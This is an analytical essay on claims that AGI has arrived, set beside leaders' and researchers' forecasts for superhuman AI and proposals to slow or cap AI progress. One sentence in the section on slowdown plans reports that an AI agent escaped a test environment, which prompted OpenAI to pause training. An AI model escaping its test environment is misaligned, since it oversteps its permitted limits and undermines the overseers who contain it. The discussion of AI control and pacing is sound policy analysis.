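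Huang then discussed radiology, which helps explain why he could announce AGI so casually. He said computer vision became superhuman around 2019 or 2020, and researchers had predicted that radiologists would disappear, but their number grew. Reading scans is one of a radiologist's tasks, but the purpose of the job is to diagnose disease, and faster reading let hospitals treat more patients. Huang applied the same reasoning to software engineers and expected Nvidia to employ more of them.

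He may well be right about radiologists, but the example involves a narrow system that does part of a job. AGI in the usual sense could presumably do much of the rest.

### From "many tasks" to no qualification

Huang brought up AGI again on 26 August 2026, during NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*. "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI," he told investors, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. TechSpot reported that he also dismissed AGI as a goal for the industry. He preferred a commercial measure, saying in the results press release that AI was "doing useful work" and that its tokens were "productive and profitable".

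"AGI for many tasks" is a strange expression because the G stands for "general", and breadth is supposed to distinguish AGI from a chess program. Still, the qualifiers "many tasks" and "we could say" made this a careful statement.

Eleven days later, on 6 September, Huang dropped the qualifications. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, congratulating OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched on 3 September (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, the chief executive of Crusoe, which had built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would come online next. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) notes that he had deleted an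 earlier version of the post that put the number of chips used for training at 300,000.

The post had more than 10 million views by the next morning. It did not define AGI, either by the tests of 2023 and 2024 or by Fridman's criterion of a billion-dollar company.

OpenAI was more guarded about its own product. Its president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters at the launch that he thought the company had reached AGI, but left readers to decide for themselves. The company's official account listed benchmark results without using the term. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

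### The reaction to the post

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did, because Nvidia sold chips to OpenAI and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. That incentive is a reason to check his claim, but not evidence against it.

Marcus had a better objection available in a list of ten things that an AI should be able to do before anyone calls it AGI. He had drawn it up with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. Roytburg connects the list with a widely cited definition of AGI as AI that matches or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". One of her examples from the list is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, but hardly any well-educated adults can do that, so an AI could fail and still be as capable as nearly everybody.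 Two others, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours, are much fairer tests.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding." He had asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The anecdote illustrates the difference between completing a task and being able to take it over from a person, but it is weak evidence about Astra.

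Halperin also looked for signs of AGI in interest rates. He argued that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates had climbed three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly moved them. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth. It is weaker evidence about Astra's capabilities, because a very capable AI might take years to change the economy, and investors can be wrong.

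Nobody had met Fridman's test by then either. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company. But he said "it's a hypothetical" until an agent does it alone or one person does it with an AI model.

### ARC Prize's two scores

One response came from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, one of the tests OpenAI had cited at the launch. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games.

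ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra at launch, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed for its models, so Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compressed long conversations. At different levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness and at least 96.7% in the other.

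The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, puts this too strongly. The harness preserved Astra's reasoning, but Astra still had to do the reasoning. A person playing one of these games also remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so the 99.9% is not obviously unfair. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra could not do at launch.

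In OpenAI's setup, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure of efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could solve the games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a comment on OpenAI's launch page.

Even so, the foundation wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched the test, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is much messier. Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that the evidence was not there yet. Their caution seems right, because the definition requires *any* skill that a human can acquire, and no set of games can establish that. A benchmark is much better at showing that a system falls short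 of AGI than at showing that it qualifies.

AI also falls short of the definition Huang gave at Stanford. He had said that AI would do well on every test anybody could imagine, and 62.7% is not a good score on games that people can solve completely. That forecast ran until early 2029, so he had no need to claim that AGI had already arrived.

### Superintelligence, one field at a time

Huang returned to the subject on 14 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. The detailed accounts of this part of the interview are in Chinese, so the translation may not match his exact words. In the transcript in *黄仁勋发声* (龙玥, 2026), a host asks whether we have reached the AGI moment, and Huang says he thinks we have. He adds that he needs a self-driving car only to drive, not to make him an omelette. Within that narrow field, he says, the car is superintelligent, with an accident rate one-tenth of a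 human's. He says AI has also reached this point in protein synthesis and in virtual screening, the use of computers to search large numbers of molecules for promising drugs.

Reports differ on whether Huang said AGI has arrived. In 杨亮's *黄仁勋再谈AI危险论* (2026), the host defines AGI as human-level intelligence and asks whether it has arrived, and Huang answers that it has. In the headline of Sina's *黄仁勋回应AI减速论* (2026), he says only that we are close to AGI. The headline is probably imprecise, because he says yes in two accounts of the exchange itself.

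His answer resembles the one he gave investors in August. When a host asked about general intelligence, Huang replied with examples of narrow intelligence. He seems to think AGI arrives one field at a time. If so, it is hard to see how it differs from a large collection of good specialised programs.

His examples of superintelligence also vary in strength. Superintelligence normally means far exceeding the *best* humans, but a car's accident rate is usually compared with that of drivers in general, including drunk and exhausted ones. A car could crash much less often than they do without driving better than an excellent driver. Proteins are a more convincing case. *黄仁勋播客现场突然接到特朗普电话* (林易, 2026) reports that Huang named AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences, as far beyond human limits. They are, but people have no natural talent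 for working out a protein's shape in their heads, so these models are superintelligent in much the same way that a pocket calculator is at multiplication.

### Do the statements fit together?

Huang does not appear to have used the phrase "god AI" in public again after January 2026. He spoke of a "god complex" in the spring, but as a jibe at other chief executives. He also does not appear to have said anything new about AGI between the end of September and his resignation in November. There is therefore no direct evidence that he still thought of god AI on a "galactic" scale when he announced that AGI had arrived, and any test of his consistency has to compare statements made months apart.

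Strictly speaking, Huang's claims that "AGI has arrived" and that "God AI just doesn't exist" are compatible, because they set very different standards. An AI can pass exams as well as a normal person, or produce a hit app, without being a great scientist. A different AI can be superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins and unable to do anything else. Both can exist while no single AI masters all six languages on Huang's list.

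Huang's standard for AGI kept changing. It was a set of tests in 2023, every conceivable test in 2024, a short-lived billion-dollar company in March 2026 and "many tasks" in August. Some of this variation came from his interviewers, since Fridman supplied the company example and the All-In hosts chose their own question. But nobody was asking him to accept a definition when he posted on X on 6 September, and he gave none. That post was incomplete by the standard he had given the Stanford audience, that you need to know what success means before you can talk about true AGI.

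A more serious difficulty is that AGI could itself work on creating God AI. In January, Huang said that he saw no researchers with a reasonable ability to create it. If AGI in the usual sense had arrived by September, it would be a new kind of researcher, and companies could run as many copies as their chips allowed. At the All-In Summit, Huang described recursive self-improvement as a combination of familiar methods, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and thought it reasonable to use AI to improve the building of AI, so he could not easily reply that AI is no use for this work. He insisted that companies must still test the result before releasing it, but that is a safety requirement and does not slow progress.

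The difficulty disappears if Huang means something weaker by AGI, an AI that is useful at many things but can't do original science. That would fit his remark that 100,000 agents have no chance of building Nvidia, and it is probably what he believes. But it makes "AGI has arrived" a much weaker claim than most people who saw the post would have understood.

The All-In remarks also raise some doubt about how distant God AI is. Protein "language" is one of the six languages it would have to master, and by September Huang thought AI had already passed human limits there. If narrow systems can master the languages one at a time, the remaining work is to combine them, along with whatever fields are still unsolved. That could take a long time, but it is a more ordinary engineering problem than the word "galactic" suggests.

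Huang's record as a forecaster is another reason for caution. In November 2023 he predicted AGI within five years, and two years and four months later he said it had arrived. If AI improved about twice as fast as he expected, he may have underestimated its pace again with god AI. Otherwise, he lowered his standard for AGI, which means he uses his terms for the stages of AI too loosely for anyone to get a timescale from them.

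## Leaders who expect AI beyond human experts within a few years

Huang put no date on god AI, but other leaders have given dates for systems that sound much like it. In early 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that AI might overtake the best human minds within about two years. Geoffrey Hinton has given a much wider range. They use different terms and standards, so their dates do not refer to the same event, and only some of those dates conflict with what Huang said.

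### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Amodei, who started out as a biologist, comes closest to Huang's subject. He dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he defined in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It could do anything on a computer that a person working remotely can, more skilfully than the most capable people in the world, and work alone for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could direct robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

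This definition is easier to meet than Huang's in some respects and harder in others. The two are close on human language. On the genome, molecules, proteins and amino acids, Amodei asks for a better biologist than the best living ones. Great biologists do not read raw DNA the way they read English. They use software, and powerful AI could too, whereas god AI has to understand the sequences "supremely well". Amodei's examples leave out physics and chemistry. His list ends in "etc." and both surely count as relevant fields, but Huang said "all", while an AI that beat the laureates in "most" fields could be weak in one of them and still meet Amodei's definition.

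Amodei's definition is stricter in other ways. It includes mathematics and programming, which are not on Huang's list, and it requires the AI to work on its own, run fast and exist in millions of copies, which Huang's does not. A system that answered every question about proteins and particles perfectly, but did nothing else, could be god AI without being powerful AI. Amodei also writes that powerful AI "might involve several interacting models", so a general model that calls on a protein model would count. Huang left open whether such a combination would count as god AI.

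Amodei's standard requires less understanding than Huang's. An AI could meet it by surpassing the leading experts, but even they understand the cell rather poorly. Powerful AI could therefore arrive in 2028 and Huang could still be correct that god AI does not exist. His "biblical" timescale would be hard to defend, though, because millions of tireless AIs with expert skill in biology and physics would by then be working on whatever was missing.

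### How Amodei's dates have moved

In October 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. *The Adolescence of Technology* came out on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), less than three weeks after Huang's interview. In it, Amodei saw "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" of it in the next few. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called it likely if existing trends continued for only another year or two.

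Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has slipped from 2026 to early 2027 and then to the middle of 2027, while his wording has strengthened from "could" to "likely". The slipping dates would fit somebody who always thinks powerful AI is a year or two away. But both changes would also fit a sensible forecaster, who would move the date back and raise the probability if the earliest possible date passed while evidence of fast progress accumulated. If Amodei is still saying "a year or two" in 2028, the first explanation will be much more plausible.

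Amodei gave two reasons in January. One was the scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. He and his co-founders were among the first to document this. If the trend continues, he wrote, AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years, a much broader claim than his definition needs. He granted that the trend might not continue, though it has lasted a decade. It also covers only skills that somebody can measure. Choosing a research question that deserves five years of work is hard to score, so the trend is weaker evidence about that skill than about coding.

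His other reason was that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next model. He thought AI might be one to two years from building its successor on its own.

By September this had become his main concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He gave no new date for powerful AI, but wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In 2024 he had counted a similar five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, so he may now think it is very close, or he may just have been writing loosely.

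The most recent statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), describes AI passing human abilities "in domain after domain". Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without human help or understanding, but might be able to "in the near future".

Amodei has money at stake as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A forecast that the company's product will soon surpass Nobel laureates can only help the sale. Karpf concluded that society should not leave the pace of AI to Amodei, whatever he sincerely believes. Amodei's financial interest seems a better reason for that conclusion than for dismissing his forecast, because he was making it long before any share sale and his call to slow down seems unlikely to attract investors.

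### Altman and OpenAI

OpenAI's firmest dates are only for systems that do AI research, which would not need any knowledge of biology. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

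On 6 September 2026, the day that Huang posted "AGI has arrived", OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built the intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported "strong progress" towards the 2028 goal. Meeting the first deadline makes the 2028 goal somewhat more credible, although OpenAI set and defined the target and measured its own results. The intern still needs supervision. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November, in which agents finished without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

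Altman also spoke about superintelligence in general at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he said that early versions might be only a couple of years away. He expected that a superintelligence would at some point run a large company better than any executive, himself included, and do better research than the best scientists. He added that data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do by the end of 2028, but acknowledged that he could be wrong. That last forecast is almost untestable because nobody knows how to add up intellectual capacity. Doing better research than the best scientists is easier to test, and is roughly the same standard as Amodei's.

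By November Altman was talking more about control than dates, and OpenAI's newest forecast came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote on 22 November that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of data, was conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) that he feared people's ability to understand and monitor AI might not keep up.

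Pachocki's evidence was log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average of −log *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave each small piece before reading it, so a lower number means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732.

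That gap is small, but the score is weak evidence about god AI. Pachocki could match 0.76 to new mathematics after the fact, but he is guessing what abilities 0.68 would bring, since no one has seen them. The score also measures how well a model predicts text, and a model could get much better at that without learning to read proteins.

### Musk and Hinton

Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, gave the boldest dates. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be smarter no later than 2027. He thought it would probably be smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. He pointed to the rate of progress and did not specify what the AI would be smarter at.

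His forecast for 2030 or 2031 contradicts Huang most directly. An AI smarter than all of humanity combined, including every geneticist, chemist and physicist, ought to understand all six of Huang's languages better than anyone does. It might still fall short of "supremely well", if that means as well as nature allows, but it would be very hard to argue that such an AI was thousands of years away from god AI.

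Musk's record on dates is poor. He told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote on X that it would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and than all humans combined by 2029. By Davos, 22 months later, he had pushed both dates back by one or two years.

His standard is so vague, though, that he may soon be able to declare success. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which helped to alarm many people in the industry. The idea that AI could be "smarter than any human" in 2026 no longer sounds absurd, at least in mathematics.

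Hinton is more cautious about dates. He once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. In 2023 he shortened this, without much confidence, to between five and 20 years, or 2028 to 2043. He gave the same five-to-20-year range for AGI in August 2025, and that December he told CNN that AI had progressed even faster than he had thought. His statement at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than expected did not include a date. It presumably favours the early part of his 2023 range, which would put him nearer to Amodei than he used to be, but it is not a forecast of a few years.

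Hinton left Google in 2023 and no longer works at a lab that trains the leading models, so his change of mind reflects how the progress looks to a well-informed outsider.

### AI research as a short cut

Amodei's forecast and OpenAI's goals are based on the argument that an AI would only have to master AI research to bring god AI within reach. It would not first have to master the genome, proteins or physics, which make up most of Huang's definition.

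That job suits AI unusually well. It is done on computers, the experiments are programs, and researchers can often tell from a score within hours or days whether a change has helped. Many copies of an AI that matched the best human researchers at this work could look for ways to learn more from scarce data, build specialised models of cells and molecules, and design laboratory experiments to supply the missing measurements. If this argument is right, we can infer very little about how long the wait will be from Huang's doubts about today's researchers. OpenAI has given a date of March 2028 for the central step.

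In 2024 Amodei argued that powerful AI would act as a virtual biologist, choosing experiments and running them through laboratory robots or human assistants. He was replying to the many biologists who doubted that AI could do much for them, because it could analyse data but not produce more or better data. He estimated that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that such discoveries could come ten times as often with many more talented researchers. His best example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for editing, even though they didn't need a bigger machine to do so.

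It is a good example, but he chose it with hindsight. Bacteria have many odd features, and in 1990 nobody could have picked out the one that would become a famous tool. Researchers first had to run experiments to find out what the system did. Better biologists would have needed less than 25 years, perhaps far less, but they could not have done it by thinking for a week.

Amodei argued that even superintelligent AI would not bring instant progress, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Cells and animals develop at their own speed, and researchers often have to do one experiment before they can design the next. Growing a cell culture can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and studies of people years or decades. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test, and he doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better,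 except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, would remain nearly as unpredictable as they are now.

These limits are a bigger problem for god AI than for powerful AI, which only has to beat human physicists, who face the same shortage of data. God AI has to understand physics supremely well, and reasoning can't replace measurements that nobody has made.

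AI research has bottlenecks too, mainly computing power. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast, according to Amdahl's law. If writing code is half the work and AI does it ten times faster, the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would no more than double the speed, because researchers would still have to wait for their chips to finish the experiments. OpenAI likewise wrote that its overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its researchers' rising output. Progress won't accelerate dramatically until AI takes over nearly all of the job or finds ways to learn as much from fewer and smaller experiments.

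This is a strong objection to forecasts of god AI by 2030, but it only weakly supports Huang's "biblical scales". A clinical trial takes years, and a large particle accelerator takes perhaps two decades to plan and build. Delays like these add up to decades. Expecting it to take centuries means believing that AI will stall before it can automate its own development, or that some of the necessary data are almost impossible to get. The second may be true in parts of physics, since some theories only show their effects at energies that no accelerator on Earth could reach, but it is much less plausible for proteins.

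### Plans to slow down

Most of these forecasts assume that developers will keep going as fast as they can, but by autumn 2026 some of the forecasters no longer wanted that. In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with roughly an employee's access. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

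In November Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. He wanted risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) that Anthropic will start with 14 days.

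The wait would delay progress less than it might seem, because researchers could keep using their previous best model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a computer model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland, writing for the group, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic had postponed a pretraining run by six weeks, which he thought would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

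Both estimates come from the same group's modelling and have wide uncertainty. The modelling assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research, so the estimates are not evidence that it will. But Amodei shares that assumption, and if it is correct, his waiting period would gain months rather than the year or two he hopes for.

Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, which encourages everyone else to race too.

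On 30 November, the day news of Amodei's plan broke, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure. It also disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment.

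A limit of this kind would rule out god AI for as long as it held, because an AI that understood every science supremely well would exceed people by about as much as any AI could. Policy could then cause the very long wait that Huang predicted, although he thought nobody should be making policy of this sort. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it or what would happen to a laboratory that did not.

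## Leaders and researchers who expect a wait to 2030 or longer

At the beginning of 2026, several prominent researchers expected a longer wait than Amodei, Altman or Musk did. Some were forecasting AGI, some an AI that learns as people do, and one the automation of all work. Most thought current methods lacked something important. Two have since shortened their forecasts, and one of them no longer expects to wait until 2030.

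### Hassabis and the missing abilities

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI, so he has worked on part of Huang's list himself. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In January 2026 he discussed AGI with Amodei at Davos. According to Fortune (2026), he gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's.

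Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026) at Davos that continual learning, which today's models lack, "has not been cracked yet". A model mostly stops learning when its training ends, whereas a doctor keeps learning from each patient. Anything new then has to fit into the model's context window, the limited amount of material it can consider at one time. Hassabis also wanted better memory and more efficient use of that window.

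At the session with Amodei, he added that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than the natural sciences because a computer can check the answers. Checking an answer in chemistry or physics often requires an experiment, and someone first has to think of a hypothesis worth testing. This is a better argument for a long wait than any Huang gave, since nearly everything on Huang's list is natural science.

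*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a test of original thought that Hassabis proposed in February. Developers would train an AI only on scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and *E* = *mc*². The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1901 than modern models train on, so an AI might fail for lack of data rather than originality. It is also a very strict test of human-level intelligence, because almost every physicist alive in 1901 would have failed it.

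Hassabis has shortened his forecast repeatedly. 程 writes that Hassabis long said AGI was at least five to ten years away. In April 2026 he thought it very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take one. In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. His central range has therefore moved from between mid-2029 and mid-2031 to between late 2028 and late 2029. His forecast is now much closer to Amodei's than it was at Davos, although he attached no probability to the new dates.

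澎湃新闻 links the change partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Hassabis runs. In February the company reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of a protein binding to a small molecule. The result is impressive for chemistry but weak evidence about a general system.

Hassabis's plans for AGI suggest that he has something less capable than god AI in mind. He told the Journal that one of the first things he would like to do with AGI is try to work out the next level of physics with it and some great human scientists. An AI that already understood physics "supremely well" would not need their help. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, likewise reports his target as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis could therefore be right about 2029 even though god AI might not exist by then.

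Hassabis shares Huang's dislike of early regulation, though Huang's reason was that god AI is too remote to plan for. Hassabis expects AGI soon. He argues that laws about a technology nobody fully understands will almost certainly be bad, and that bad regulation does more harm than none, so his case does not depend on Huang's timescale.

### A decade, or five to 20 years

Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, who both helped found OpenAI, gave their forecasts to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the autumn of 2025. Karpathy said AGI was still a decade away, a forecast that "sent shockwaves through the tech world" (Roytburg, 2025).

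Companies had promised that 2025 would be the year of agents, but Karpathy thought agents would take a decade. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted Karpathy's high standard for agents. Karpathy thought an agent should be "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire", which excludes a program that completes some tasks in a loop.

Karpathy's estimate of a decade is an intuition based on about 15 years of seeing how other people's predictions turned out. *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025) quotes him as saying that the remaining problems are "tractable" and "surmountable" but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me." His experience gives the estimate some weight, particularly because he is a former head of AI at Tesla and saw up close how long self-driving cars were taking. But the estimate doesn't distinguish problems that will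 take two years from those that will take eight, so it is hard to update when one of them is solved.

Eleven months later, OpenAI announced its automated research intern. It works in one profession, on well-defined tasks and under supervision, so Karpathy might reasonably refuse to call it an employee. Still, that is a lot of progress for the first year of his ten-year forecast.

Sutskever left OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist, in 2024 and founded the company Safe Superintelligence. His target was an AI that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result. He expected it in five to 20 years, or between late 2030 and late 2045. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on AI’s future* (2025) summarises his reasoning. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", when laboratories could count on larger models being better. He thought that breakthroughs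 would now depend more on new research ideas than on computing power.

If Sutskever is right that progress depends on new ideas, a wide range of dates makes sense, because nobody can predict a discovery the way engineers can estimate when a larger data centre will open. He had a commercial reason to believe in new ideas, since his company was pursuing what he called a "different technical approach". Even so, his view supports Huang's remark that no researcher has a reasonable ability to create god AI. The two men differ over how long that will remain true. Sutskever allowed at most two decades for his learning system, and a machine that can learn any subject better than people can would have a good chance of later mastering Huang's six languages.

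Karpathy's and Sutskever's forecasts are both more than a year old and predate all the progress of 2026, so they may not reflect what either man expects now.

### LeCun and the limits of text

Yann LeCun gives no date. He argues that the main method of the past few years will never reach human-level intelligence. LeCun built the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images, in the late 1980s, and later spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He left to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion to build "world models" (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A world model learns how the physical world behaves and predicts the effects of actions on it.

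In a recent interview reported by IT之家, a Chinese technology site, he made his case with some arithmetic. A typical large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text that is publicly available online. At three bytes each, they come to between 60 and 90 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

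16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that by the age of four, a child has taken in about 100 terabytes of data through its eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train the largest models. Reading all of that text would take a person thousands of years. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not establish this, because bytes measure the size of a file, not how much anyone can learn from it. Most of what a child sees each second is nearly identical to what it saw the second before, while internet text includes several thousand years of discoveries. People blind from birth also grow up as intelligent as anyone else without any of those 115 terabytes. They do have touch, hearing and a body that moves, so LeCun could still be right that some contact with the world is necessary,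 but the number of bytes would not be the reason.

LeCun has better evidence in the things machines cannot do. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reported that in Seoul in October he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. Nor can any robot do a task it has not been trained for. He explained that predicting the next word works well in coding and mathematics because the sequences there are predictable, but most information about the real world is much less predictable. Anthropic's AI later found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that does not refute his argument, because he had already said that the method works well in mathematics.

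His conclusion also applies only to models trained on text alone. Developers now train the leading models on images and sound too, and let them learn by trial and error, so "text alone will never be enough" could be true without ruling out the systems that companies are building.

LeCun's argument resembles Huang's remark that proteins don't understand English. Both men deny that skill with words brings an understanding of everything else. Huang would still train models to predict sequences, but would use many separate models for other kinds of data. LeCun thinks that sequence prediction fails on most of reality, and wants to replace it with a new kind of general model.

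Which of them is right probably depends on the item in Huang's list. DNA and proteins are already sequences, so they suit Huang's approach, and ESM2 has shown that the approach works on proteins. Physics suits it less well because events such as a collision between two objects are continuous, and a programmer has to decide how to turn them into symbols.

World models alone would not produce god AI, though. A four-year-old has absorbed LeCun's 100 terabytes and knows that a cup will fall off a table, but cannot read a genome. Supreme understanding of molecules requires data that sight cannot provide. LeCun is trying to give AI the common sense that children and animals have, and a god AI as Huang defined it might not need much of it.

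### Erdil's two forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the most useful forecast of this group because he put numbers on two outcomes. He discussed them with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on 27 November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode that Patel moderated.

One outcome is an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. It would come from what Erdil calls a "software-only singularity", in which AI recursively improves itself while the supply of chips and real data stays roughly fixed. If this continues for long enough before the improvements run out, AI might make ten years of progress in six months.

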